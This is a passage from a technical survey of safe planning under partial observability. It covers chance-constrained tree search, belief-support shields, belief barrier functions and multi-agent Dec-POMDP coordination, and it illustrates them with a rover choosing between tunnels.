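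Now suppose the rover has to cross two bridges, exactly one of which will collapse under it. The risk at each bridge is again 0.5, and the rule again gives 0.75, but the rover is certain to fail. Underestimating the risk in this way could lead the planner to accept a hopeless route, whereas the earlier overestimate only makes it too cautious. Hidden faults that persist, like bad brakes, usually lead to overestimates.

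If E is a failure now and E′ a failure later, the exact rule is

$$P(E \text{ or } E') = P(E) + \big(1-P(E)\big)\,P(E' \mid \text{not } E).$$

The planner has to calculate the later risk assuming that the agent has survived so far. For the brakes, the later risk is then 0 and the total is 0.5. For the bridges, the later risk is 1 and the total is 1. RAO* calculates risk this way. With ConstrainedZero, a designer can simulate complete runs and compare the share that fail with the planner's estimate. ConstrainedZero's rule can also discount later risk, but distant failures then count for less, and the estimate can miss them in a long run.

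### Keeping only safe actions in the tree

Penalty-based searches may satisfy their constraint only after very many simulations. Zhitnikov and Indelman instead delete unsafe actions during the search, so the tree contains only actions that have passed every check so far. They call a belief safe if it gives the safe states a total probability of at least δ. The planner checks each new belief that a simulation creates. If the belief is unsafe, the planner deletes the action that led to it and corrects the averages further up the tree.

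The correction matters because those averages include rewards from the deleted action. Suppose that after a "clear" reading the rover has simulated tunnel A 60 times, earning 10 each time, and tunnel B 40 times, earning 6 each time. The average is 8.4. If δ is 95%, the planner deletes A because it is only 80% likely to be clear. The average should then be 6, and without the correction the planner would overvalue every path leading to that reading.

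Unsafe actions can also distort a penalty-based search in the opposite direction, by making a good region look dangerous. In one test, a robot vacuum cleaner had to reach an exit without crossing a forbidden area. Neither planner caused a collision in 70 runs, but the penalty-based one moved as far from the forbidden area as possible and never reached the exit, because its estimates included actions it would never have chosen. In a light-dark problem with a cliff and a pit, where each planner had only 15 simulations per decision, the penalty-based planner crashed in 16 of 70 runs. The new planner never crashed, but its reward was lower, at −115 compared with −76.

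The planner checks each belief twice, before and after the simulated observation. The first check is necessary because a short search samples only a few observations. If entering a room has a 50% risk, a favourable reading might lower that to 20%, and a planner that had sampled only this reading would miss the danger. The belief before the reading still shows 50%. In a test where a robot had to push a puck into a goal without touching the edges, the first check made a large difference over 20 runs per setting:

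| Required probability δ | Check before the observation | Runs without a collision | Puck reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| 70% | No | 30% | 90% |
| 100% | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| 100% | No | 20% | 90% |

Even with δ = 100%, a search that skipped the first check led to collisions in 80% of runs. So a tree with no known unsafe actions can still be dangerous if the planner has sampled too little. The limit also applies to each belief separately, so it permits more total risk over a longer run, as any per-step limit does.

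Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that a version of their search converges to the best value that meets the constraint, and that the probability of a given error falls exponentially as simulations increase. The proof requires bounded rewards and a way of sampling actions that has some chance of coming arbitrarily close to the best one. The starting belief and the robot's motion must also be bounded for the constraint to remain achievable. If the motion model allows arbitrarily large errors, as a Gaussian does, every action will eventually produce an unsafe sample, and the planner will delete that action. The proof also treats the particle filter's updates as exact, so it doesn't cover hazards that the particles no longer represent.

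A planner can also delete too many actions. In one test with many small obstacles, the planner deleted every action, including staying still, because some particles placed the robot inside an obstacle. Removing those particles first solved the problem, since a robot that is still running can't have crashed.

### Choosing a method and spotting a search that stopped too early

Planning in advance is usually worthwhile for a small problem with a known model, because engineers can examine the whole policy before anyone relies on it. A search that weights cost with a Lagrange multiplier suits a large problem with a budget on average cost. Such searches are still a standard baseline, for instance in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026). Separate multipliers are worth the extra simulations if the agent must adapt its caution to what it observes, especially if the budget must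 hold after every observation.

When the limit is on the probability of failure, RAO* suits small discrete problems, and ConstrainedZero suits large ones if a good simulator and time for training are available. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that nobody knows how much the errors of ConstrainedZero's network will grow when real data differ from the simulation. Their own search does not depend on such a network and is a better choice if the agent may have to act at any moment, provided that a limit on each belief is strict enough for the task.

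An online search can stop too early without any obvious sign that it has. If an action has a 1% chance of disaster and the planner simulates it 50 times, there is a 61% chance that none of the simulations ends in disaster. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 simulations of that action. An estimated risk of zero is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the planner also reports how many simulations produced it.

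Other warning signs depend on the method. In a search that adjusts a penalty weight on risk, the weight may still be rising or falling when time runs out. In ConstrainedZero, every action tried may have an estimated risk above the target. In a search that deletes unsafe actions, the planner may still be deleting options at the top of the tree. To test any of these methods, the designer can save beliefs from simulated runs and search again from each with ten times as many simulations. If the chosen action often changes, or its estimated risk rises, the agent needs more time per decision or a simpler problem. If the longer search finds that no action meets the limit, more computing time won't help, and the designer has to provide a fallback, such as stopping, after checking that it is safe.

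## Blocking unsafe actions while the system runs

A planner that stops its search too early may choose a dangerous action, and an agent that is still learning by trial and error will choose many. A filter between the agent and its surroundings can block these actions before they take effect. When the state is hidden, the filter must use the belief or a summary of it. Shields do this for problems with finitely many states and actions, and belief barrier functions do it for continuous motion.

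### Shields that track what is possible

A shield for hidden states usually keeps only the belief support. When the agent takes action a and observes o, the old support B becomes

$$B' = \{\, s' : Z(s',a,o) > 0 \text{ and } T(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

A state is in the new support if the agent could have reached it from some state in the old support and could have received this observation there.

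*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives the example of a robot on a slippery grid. Each move takes the robot one cell, but 20% of the time it slides two. After one move east from the corner, the robot may be in column 2 or column 3. A second move east could take it to column 3, 4 or 5, and there is an obstacle in column 5. The shield therefore blocks the second move, even though the robot would hit the obstacle only if it slid both times.

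Looking one step ahead isn't enough, because a harmless action can still lead to a place with no safe way out. Designers therefore compute the *winning region*, which is the set of supports from which some policy can meet the safety requirement for certain. For a reach-avoid requirement, the calculation goes as follows:

1. List every support that contains no unsafe state.
2. For each support on the list, cross out any action that could lead to a support not on the list.
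3. Remove every support from which the remaining actions offer no route to the goal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose a ramp leads down to a ledge, and every way off the ledge may be rocky. The first round removes the ledge. The next round removes the option of driving down the ramp, along with any place where that was the only option. The remaining supports form the winning region. From each of them, the agent has some chance of reaching the goal and no chance of leaving the region, so it can keep trying until it succeeds. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is in the winning region.

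For the rover, step 2 always rules out entering tunnel A, because "rocky" never leaves the support. The shield permits only taking another reading or entering tunnel B.

A less accurate sensor could open tunnel A if it never reported "clear" in a rocky tunnel. If it reported "rocky" in half of all clear tunnels, it would be right only 75% of the time, compared with 80% for the rover's sensor, but a single "clear" reading would still remove "rocky" from the support.

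The shield also can't make the rover go anywhere, so the rover could satisfy it by taking readings forever. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually reach the goal if it keeps trying every allowed action in any situation that keeps recurring. Choosing at random among the allowed actions is enough, but there is no limit on how long this may take.

### What the designer has to know

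This calculation uses only whether each probability is zero. As *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* explains, two beliefs with the same support are either both in the winning region or both outside it.

The designer still needs a correct list of possible transitions and observations. If the agent only has to avoid unsafe states, the model may include transitions that can't really happen, which makes the shield more cautious. If the agent must also reach a goal, Carr and colleagues require the model to contain exactly the real transitions, because the model's only route to the goal might depend on one that can't happen. Leaving out a real transition is dangerous in both cases. For example, if the model leaves out the possibility that the robot slides two cells, the shield would let it slide into obstacles.

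Sometimes nobody knows in advance which actions are unsafe. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) presents a method in which agents store each catastrophic combination of state and action in a shared database and forbid it from then on. Every agent then learns from one agent's accident, but the method cannot prevent that first accident. It also assumes that the agent can tell which action caused the harm, which is hard if the action that made a crash unavoidable came many steps before it.

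### Too many supports to list

A problem with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, or about 137 billion for 37 states. Observations rule out some of them, but the number still grows exponentially in the worst case.

*A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) avoids building the full list by searching directly for policies with little memory, which it notes are often good enough in practice. The search uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* extends this idea to whole winning regions. Starting from the goal, its method repeatedly looks for a simple policy that is certain to reach the region found so far, and adds the supports from which that policy works. The method can handle problems with billions of supports, though it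 may stop before it has found the entire region. If it does, the resulting shield is still safe but blocks more actions than necessary.

Almost all of the computation happens before the agent starts. Scarbro and Mangal, who designed a different shield for perception with uncertain error rates, found that a support-based shield needs only microseconds per decision.

### Shielding an agent that is learning

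Carr and colleagues tested shields on six simulated grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps, reaching an exit before a faster robot catches the agent, and travelling between refuelling stations. The table shows average results over the six tasks for REINFORCE, a standard learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to high rewards. Each task had 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

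| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield suddenly switched off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield gradually switched off | 27 | 5 |

The agent violated the requirement in 63% of its training episodes without a shield and in none with one. The proof implies that the shielded agent would have no violations, because the simulator matched the shield's model exactly. The result therefore doesn't show how well a shield works when its model is wrong.

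The two switch-off settings tested whether an agent could learn safe habits from a shield and then do without it. After 1,000 episodes, the shield either switched off at once or applied with a steadily falling probability. The gradual version let the agent experience some penalties while the shield still caught most mistakes. Five violations are far fewer than 1,023, but this agent's safety is no longer guaranteed.

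Shields also helped the agents learn. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With a shield, it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it found the reward early and often. In another task, an unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner, where its reward averaged −100, although the best possible was 991. Giving an agent the belief support as an extra input, without blocking any actions, improved learning less than a shield did and didn't prevent violations.

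Shielding didn't always help. In the task with the faster robot, an agent choosing at random among the allowed actions reached the exit only 8% of the time. In the refuelling task with very short episodes, the shield kept sending the rover back to refuel, while an unshielded agent often reached the goal by risking running out of fuel.

Computing the shields took between 2 seconds, for the maze with 37 states, and 167 seconds, for a task with 5,976.

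### Joining a shield to tree search

Sheng and colleagues added shields to POMCP, the tree search that plans from simulated histories. The planner can check only the next real action before it starts searching, or every action it simulates. One shield can cover the whole problem, or smaller shields can cover separate parts. All four combinations avoided unsafe states in every test.

The table shows averages over ten runs for the two methods that use smaller shields. Reaching the goal earned 1,000. The times show how many seconds each of the three planners, in order, spent searching per step.

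| Task (number of states) | No shield: unsafe visits | No shield: reward | Next action checked: reward | Every simulated action checked: reward | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (82) | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 | 0.13 / 0.18 / 0.28 |
| Refuel (470) | 40.0 | 742 | −260 | 761 | 1.19 / 1.41 / 0.81 |
| Refuel (1,081) | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 | 1.54 / 1.15 / 0.62 |
| RockSample (4,157) | 0.7 | 1,001 | 841 | 1,062 | 0.16 / 0.32 / 0.32 |
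| RockSample (1.2 million) | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 | 0.87 / 1.33 / 1.40 |

Checking only the next action led to poor rewards because the planner still estimated each option's value from simulated futures that included forbidden actions. It could head for a shortcut, find it blocked on arrival, and have to start again. Checking every simulated action avoids this and sometimes saves time, since the planner doesn't explore branches it can't use. In the largest task, however, enforcing safety still reduced the reward by almost half.

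These methods have a weakness that the learning agents of Carr and colleagues didn't have. POMCP represents the belief with particles, so the planner gives the shield the states the particles occupy rather than the true support. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may miss an unsafe state, as any particle filter can when a hazard is rare. Tracking the exact support separately would fix this, but it would have to be updated after every step.

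### Building a shield from parts

As problems grow, computing a shield for the whole problem soon takes too long. Sheng and colleagues allowed one hour to compute the winning region, which wasn't enough for the Refuel task with 1,081 states or the two largest RockSample tasks. Smaller shields could be computed within that limit for all of them.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) develop this approach for learning agents in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*. For example, they divide a grid into quadrants and compute a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can check where the agent would end up when leaving. If the goal is outside a part, the exits towards it serve as local goals. When the agent's support spans several parts, the agent may take an action only if all the relevant shields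 allow it.

| Task | States | One shield | Shield in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Over 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu report that the largest solvable problem grew from 9,690 states to 49,235 in Intercept, about fivefold, and from 257 to 401 in Obstacle. These gains are smaller than the two orders of magnitude that the paper describes.

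Agents with either kind of shield had no violations. During learning, 90% of runs succeeded with a single shield, 75% with a shield split into parts, and 25% with no shield. After learning, agents with either shield succeeded in 95% of runs, and the unshielded agent succeeded in 40%.

A shield that is split into parts can block safe plans. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, a robot on the slippery grid has just entered a second room. Moving east has a 20% chance of hitting one obstacle, and moving south has an 80% chance of hitting another. The robot can still be certain of success by stepping back into the first room and trying again until it slides two cells and lands past the awkward spot. But because this plan keeps crossing the border between the rooms, neither room's shield can confirm that it works. How many safe plans are blocked this way depends on where the borders are, and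 in these studies people chose them by hand.

### When there are infinitely many states

Positions and speeds are continuous, so a real robot has infinitely many possible supports. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by finding a small set of variables that the agent needs to remember.

Their example is a robot flying towards a wall with two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot gets a height reading only once, from a beacon that is off by exactly one unit, and it never finds out whether the reading was too high or too low. It stores the reading as w and adjusts it whenever it climbs or descends, so its true height is always w − 1 or w + 1. If it steers w to 1.5, its height is either 0.5 or 2.5, and it passes through a door in both cases.

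The memory has to preserve the right details. If the robot stored only that its height was within one unit of w, it couldn't rule out hitting the wall between the doors. Pan and colleagues' program first analyses short safe runs to work out which variables to store and what they imply about the hidden state. It then treats those variables as a visible state and computes safe actions by formula, without listing the possible values. On 29 of 30 problems with continuous states and actions, it either found a safe strategy or proved that none exists, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. Like a support-based shield, it uses no probabilities, so it can't accept a small risk in return for a better route.

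### Barrier functions on beliefs

Engineers who can accept a small risk can apply a control barrier function to the particles of a belief, as Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) do in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*. They argue that tree search is poorly suited to reaching a goal, gathering information and staying safe all at once, because avoiding a collision requires very frequent decisions while the other two require looking far ahead. They therefore give each job to a separate layer.

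The first layer steers towards the goal as if the average of the particles were the true position. The second changes this command as little as possible while making sure that the robot gathers information. It uses a *Lyapunov function*, a number W(b) that is positive while the robot is too uncertain about its position and reaches zero once the robot has located itself well enough. At each measurement, the command must reduce W on average:

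$$\mathbb{E}[W(b_{\text{next}})] \le c\,W(b), \qquad 0 < c < 1.$$

With c close to 1, the robot can put off gathering information until it is nearer the goal. Nobody knows a formula for W in a space of thousands of particles, so a neural network learns an approximation by reinforcement learning, but the theory guarantees progress only for an exact W.

The third layer is the safety filter. As before, h(x) is the safety margin at state x. The filter uses B = 1/h, which grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero. If u_info is the command from the second layer, the filter solves

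$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{info}}\|$$

subject to the following condition for each protected particle xᵢ:

$$\nabla B(x_i)^{\top}\big(f(x_i) + g(x_i)u\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tr}\big[\sigma^{\top}\nabla^2 B(x_i)\,\sigma\big] \le \alpha(h(x_i)).$$

Here f(xᵢ) + g(xᵢ)u is the particle's motion under command u, and σ is the strength of random disturbances. The left side is the average rate at which B rises, and the right side limits that rate more tightly as the particle nears danger. A single command has to satisfy the condition for every protected particle. Since each condition is linear in u, a computer can solve the problem many times per second.

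### How many particles to protect

Protecting every particle would often leave the robot unable to move, so the filter ignores a few of the worst ones. *Conformal prediction* determines how many it may ignore. When numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution, the last one is equally likely to have any rank, from smallest to largest. The chance that the 100th number exceeds all 99 earlier ones is therefore at most 1 in 100.

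In general, if δ is the accepted risk, the bound is the r-th smallest of the k earlier numbers, where

$$r = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

This works only if r is no larger than k, which requires at least (1 − δ)/δ samples, or 99 for a risk of 1% and 999 for a risk of 0.1%. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

The filter treats the true state as one more draw from the same distribution as the particles. With 8,000 particles and an allowed risk of 1%, it must keep 7,921 particles safe and may ignore the other 79. It ranks the particles by their lowest safety margin since the last measurement, so the guarantee covers the whole interval between two measurements. Earlier belief barrier functions limited the risk only at each separate moment.

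Over M intervals, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is (1 − δ)^M. A robot that takes five measurements per second goes through 50 intervals in ten seconds, so with a 1% risk per interval, its guaranteed probability of staying safe is only 60.5%. Guaranteeing 99% over those ten seconds would require a risk of about 0.02% per interval and at least 4,975 particles. The formula also assumes that having survived so far doesn't make the next interval more dangerous, which was false for the rover with two bridges.

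The guarantee also requires that the optimisation always has a solution and that no new measurement suddenly shifts too many particles into the unsafe area. The particles must be independent samples from the correct belief, so a stuck sensor or a wrong motion model would invalidate the bound.

### How the layers performed

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova compared their controller with two tree-search planners for constrained POMDPs, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, in 100 simulations of each of two problems. In the light-dark problem, a robot on a line gets its best position readings right at the edge of the unsafe area. In the antenna problem, a robot on a plane measures only its distance from an antenna. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, stayed safe, and did both.

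| Controller | Light-dark: reached / safe / both | Antenna: reached / safe / both |
|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, short time steps | 52 / 86 / 47 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| CPFT-DPW, short time steps | 66 / 79 / 56 | 0 / 99 / 0 |
| Goal layer only | 51 / 100 / 51 | 53 / 37 / 33 |
| Goal and safety layers | 51 / 100 / 51 | 5 / 98 / 5 |
| Goal and information layers | 100 / 3 / 3 | 97 / 41 / 40 |
| All three layers | 99 / 100 / 99 | 95 / 98 / 95 |

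In the antenna problem, the safety filter alone kept the robot safe but usually stopped it from making progress, because the robot was too unsure of its position to pass the unsafe area. Gathering information without the filter did even worse in the light-dark problem, where the robot had to go right next to the danger to get the best readings.

The tree-search results support the argument about time scales. With time steps ten times longer, CPFT-DPW reached the light-dark goal in 90% of runs, up from 66%, but stayed safe in only 35%, down from 79%. The comparison isn't entirely even because the tree-search planners were built to maximise reward within a limit on average cost. To use them, the researchers had to replace the reach-avoid requirement with distances to the goal and to the unsafe area.

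In another simulation, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. It wouldn't move under a 1% risk limit, so the researchers allowed 10% per interval. Over 50 measurements, that guarantees only a 0.5% probability of staying safe. In practice, the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on how strongly the controller favoured gathering information. The filter clearly helped, but the formal bound is almost uninformative for a run of that length.

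The hardware tests used a platform that floats on air bearings, so it moves like a spacecraft in two dimensions. It had a map and a rough measure of its speed, and it detected impacts with an onboard motion sensor. The belief had 8,000 particles, and the safety filter ran 50 times per second. In one test, the platform bumped into the top wall to find its vertical position, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped again to confirm that it was at the repair station. In another, it needed one bump from one starting point and three from a different one. These runs show that the method is fast enough for a real robot, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

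### What the two kinds of filter guarantee

| | Belief-support shield | Belief barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable problems | Finite lists of states and actions | Continuous motion |
| Guarantee | No unsafe state, for any length of run | A chosen probability of safety in each interval |
| Required model | Which transitions and observations are possible | Motion, disturbances and sensor probabilities |
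| Main computation | Before the run | During the run |
| Main weakness | Treats every possible danger alike | The guarantee weakens over long runs |

In the rover's case, a filter that may ignore the worst 1% of particles would keep the rover out of tunnel A after three "clear" readings, when the tunnel is rocky in about 1.5% of the particles. It would let the rover in after four, when the share is about 0.4%. The support-based shield would never let it in. The shield's caution makes little sense when the risk is wheel damage, but it would be reasonable if the tunnel might contain a person.

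Heck and colleagues, who work with visible states, note that absolute safety is often unattainable and design shields that guarantee a chosen probability of safety instead. With several agents, either kind of filter would need a separate belief or support for each one, because the agents don't share a history.

### When no action is left

If the model is correct, an agent that starts in the winning region always has at least one allowed action. A shield that only avoids unsafe states can still let the agent into a dead end where the shield blocks every action. Carr and colleagues therefore used reach-avoid shields, which also require a route to the goal.

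An agent can still have no allowed action if it starts outside the winning region or if the model is wrong. For example, if there were even a tiny chance of a rockfall in tunnel B, the shield would block both tunnels. If the rover received an observation that is impossible under the model, the update would remove every state from the support, and there would be nothing left to base a decision on.

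A barrier filter fails when no command satisfies all its conditions. For example, one cluster of particles may require the robot to turn left while another requires it to turn right. The safety guarantee ends at that moment, even if the robot acts sensibly.

The filter can also leave the robot with safe commands that make no progress. This happened to the robot that located itself by bumping into walls. After one bump, its particles formed separate clusters, and the direct route would have taken many of them through the unsafe area. The filter blocked that route, and the robot stayed where it was until time ran out. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova addressed this by monitoring W. If W doesn't fall for one second, the robot switches to the direction expected to provide the most information. This freed the robot in their test, but it isn't guaranteed to work every time.

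Some controllers avoid the problem by never forbidding an action outright. The controller by Enwerem and colleagues penalizes tail risk instead, so it always has a command to give, but that command may exceed the risk limit.

If the filter forbids actions, the designer has to decide in advance what the system does when no allowed action remains. Shperberg and colleagues switch to a default policy, which is only as safe as the designer has made it. A rover can usually stop and wait for instructions, but an aircraft can't. The designer can count safe stopping places, such as parking spots or landing sites, as goals when computing the winning region. The shield then allows only actions that keep a guaranteed route to the main goal or to one of those places.

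## Planning for a team whose members see different things

A single rover with no other safe action can usually stop and wait. In a team, even stopping can be dangerous, because a rover that stops inside a tunnel blocks the next one, which may not have detected it. The safety of an action therefore depends on what the other agents are about to do, and each agent chooses its actions using observations that the others may not have. This is true even when all agents share one goal, as in a Dec-POMDP.

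### What a teammate's hidden observations change

Each team member needs to estimate both the state and what its teammates will do. A rover whose sensor reads "clear" needs the probability of rocks and the probability that its teammate is about to enter the same tunnel. The second probability depends on the teammate's reading and how the teammate will respond to it, which may depend on what the teammate expects the first rover to do. Planners avoid this endless chain of guesses by fixing every rover's rules in advance. Each rover can then use the sensor's error rates to work out what the other will probably do.

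The rovers' rules also have to be compatible. Suppose each rover takes one reading and then enters A, enters B or waits. Each has 3 × 3 = 9 possible rules, which makes 81 pairs, and only 35 of these never send both rovers into the same tunnel. Without communication, the rovers can rule out a crash only by reserving each tunnel for one of them in advance, as all 35 pairs do. For example, if rover 1 may enter either A or B depending on its reading, rover 2 must always wait.

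An action can also carry information. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, count this signalling among the main challenges of planning for a team. If rover 2 can see rover 1, rover 1 could back up a metre whenever it reads "rocky", and rover 2 would learn the reading without a radio. Apart from sending the signal, backing up only wastes time, so a planner that considered only its direct effect would never choose it. The signal works only if both rovers use the same code. If rover 1 backs up to avoid a pothole, rover 2 will overestimate the risk of rocks.

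### Why planning for two agents is so hard

A local policy specifies one agent's action after every sequence of observations it might receive. With three actions and two possible observations, an agent that acts twice needs one action for the start and one for each observation. That gives 3³ = 27 local policies, and two agents have 27² = 729 joint policies. The last column of the table shows how many policies a single planner would have if it saw both agents' observations and controlled both agents.

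| Steps | Situations each agent plans for | Joint policies of two separate agents | Policies of one planner that sees everything the agents see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 729 | 59,049 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.8 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 4 | 15 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁸¹ |

The single planner has far more policies to choose from, yet its problem is easier in the worst case. It always has one belief, and it can work out the best joint action for each belief separately. Two separate agents can't split the problem this way. If rover 1 changes what it does after reading "clear", rover 2's best response to each of its own readings may change, because rover 2 never knows which reading rover 1 received. A planner for separate agents therefore has to evaluate their whole policies together.

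Bernstein and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents, two or more. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can guess and check in exponential time. Some of these problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so Dec-POMDPs have none either. Nobody has proved this for POMDPs. An exact algorithm for teams most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, with a running time that grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a problem of size n. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6.

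Their proof uses a puzzle in which a square grid must be covered with tiles, subject to rules about which tiles may be neighbours. In the corresponding team problem, each agent is shown one of two randomly chosen cells and names a tile for it without knowing the other agent's cell. The team is penalised if the cells are the same but the tiles differ, or if the cells are neighbours and the tiles don't fit. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both have memorised the same valid tiling of the whole grid. They learn their cells one binary digit at a time, so a problem with only 40 steps can encode a puzzle of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, which is over a million.

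Better sensors don't necessarily make the problem easier. Bernstein and colleagues showed that with three or more agents, it remains NEXP-complete even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the exact state, as long as no single agent has all of them. Sinha and colleagues note that finding an approximately optimal solution is also hard in general.

### What free communication buys

If every agent can share its observations with the others instantly, without loss or penalty, all agents have the same history and therefore the same belief. Each agent can compute the same joint action from this belief and carry out its own part. The problem is then an ordinary POMDP whose actions are joint actions and whose observations are combinations of the agents' observations, so all the single-agent methods apply.

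A radio can allow the rovers to use tunnel A when they otherwise never could. Suppose a rover may enter A only if the risk of rocks is at most 10%. One "clear" reading leaves a risk of 20%, so without a radio neither rover may enter. If they exchange readings and both are "clear", the risk falls to 5.9% and one of them may enter. Both readings are "clear" in 34% of runs (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²).

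Barrier functions also work for a team with a shared belief. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for keeping the team's belief inside a chosen safe set. Barrier functions can be combined with "and" and "or" to express requirements such as "rover 1 or rover 2 stays in radio range". The method looks one step ahead and can control the team by itself or correct another planner's commands. It doesn't need to round beliefs to a grid, and its designers demonstrated it in a detailed simulation with different kinds of robots.

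Planning for a large team still takes a lot of computation with the shared belief. Ten agents with four actions each have more than a million joint actions. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) point out that the complexity of even the efficient learning methods based on information sharing grows exponentially with the number of agents.

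### When messages are late or lost

If messages arrive one step late, each agent knows everything except its teammates' latest observations. The *common information approach* uses an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all agents know. The coordinator chooses a rule for each agent, such as "enter A if your latest reading is clear, otherwise wait", because the right action may depend on an observation that the coordinator hasn't seen. Since every agent knows the common information, each can work out the coordinator's choice without a real coordinator.

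This again gives a single POMDP, but one whose actions are combinations of rules. With three actions and two possible observations per agent, the number of combinations for two agents grows as follows:

| Delay | Choices at each step |
|---|---|
| None | 9 joint actions |
| 1 step | 81 pairs of rules |
| 2 steps | 6,561 pairs of rules |
| 3 steps | 43 million pairs of rules |

Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, call the approach conceptually sound but computationally intractable in general. It becomes more practical when the private information is small. In their model, all agents see a shared part of the state and one another's actions, and each also has a private part that develops independently. Each agent then needs to remember only the current value of its private part,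 not the whole history.

Lost messages are more dangerous, because the agents may disagree about what information they share. Suppose the rovers exchange readings over a radio that loses 10% of messages. Their plan is that if both readings are "clear", rover 1 takes A and rover 2 takes B. Otherwise rover 1 takes B and rover 2 waits. A rover that receives no message assumes that the other reading was "rocky". If both readings are "clear" but only rover 1's message arrives, rover 2 believes that rover 1 is going to A, so it enters B. Rover 1 has received nothing, so it assumes "rocky" and enters B too. This happens in 0.34 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 3.1% of runs, although both rovers follow the plan correctly.

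More messages can't make both rovers certain that they agree, because the rover that sends the last message never knows whether it arrived. But the designer can choose what happens when a message is missing. If rover 2 enters B only after rover 1 has confirmed that it is taking A, a lost confirmation makes rover 2 wait unnecessarily, but the crash can no longer happen.

Indelman notes that planners for several robots commonly assume the robots have consistent beliefs, which would require them to share data far too often. Indelman proposes that robots communicate only when differences in their beliefs could change what they do. Each robot starts from the last history they all shared and considers what the others may have seen since. If every possibility leads to the same joint action, the robots can act without communicating. Otherwise they exchange data first.

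Suppose the rovers last agreed on a 1.5% risk of rocks and that A's expected cost must not exceed 5. Each then takes one more reading. Even two "rocky" readings would raise the risk only to 20% and the expected cost to 2, so neither rover needs to message the other. If they had last agreed on 20%, two "rocky" readings would raise the risk to 80% and the expected cost to 8. A rover that had just read "rocky" would have to call the other before acting.

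### Computing a plan for agents that can't talk

If the agents can't communicate during a run, a central planner can still choose all their rules beforehand. This *designer's approach* goes back to the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen in 1973. The planner observes nothing during the run, but it can use the rules it chose to calculate how likely each combination of state and histories is. For example, after the two rovers have each taken one reading, there is a 32% chance that A is rocky and both have read "rocky", a 16% chance that A is rocky and their readings differ, and a 2% chance that A is rocky and both have read "clear". The same three figures apply to the cases where A is clear, with the readings reversed.

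The planner uses these probabilities as a single agent uses its belief. Once the planner has chosen the rules for the next step, it can calculate the next set of probabilities exactly, so it can apply Bellman's principle again and work backwards from the last step. But the calculation can become very large. If each agent receives one of two possible observations at each step, two agents have over a million combinations of observation histories after ten steps.

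Heuristic search avoids examining most plans. It builds a joint policy one step at a time and adds an optimistic estimate of the reward from the remaining steps, for instance by assuming that the agents can communicate from then on. It drops a branch if this optimistic total is below the value of a complete plan it has already found. Dibangoye and colleagues' algorithm FB-HSVI (2016) searches over the designer's probabilities and comes within a chosen distance of the optimum. To keep the problem manageable, it groups histories together and uses only a window of recent ones. PF-MAA*, which Koops, Junges and Jansen published in 2024, can't guarantee a near-optimal plan, but it calculates an upper limit on the reward any plan could achieve, so a user can see how much reward the plan might be missing.

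Another approach improves one agent's policy at a time. The planner holds the other agents' policies fixed and treats them as part of the environment, which leaves a single-agent problem. It finds the best response for that agent, moves on to the next, and repeats this until no change to a single agent's policy improves the plan. The team may still have a poor plan that can be improved only by changing several agents' policies at once.

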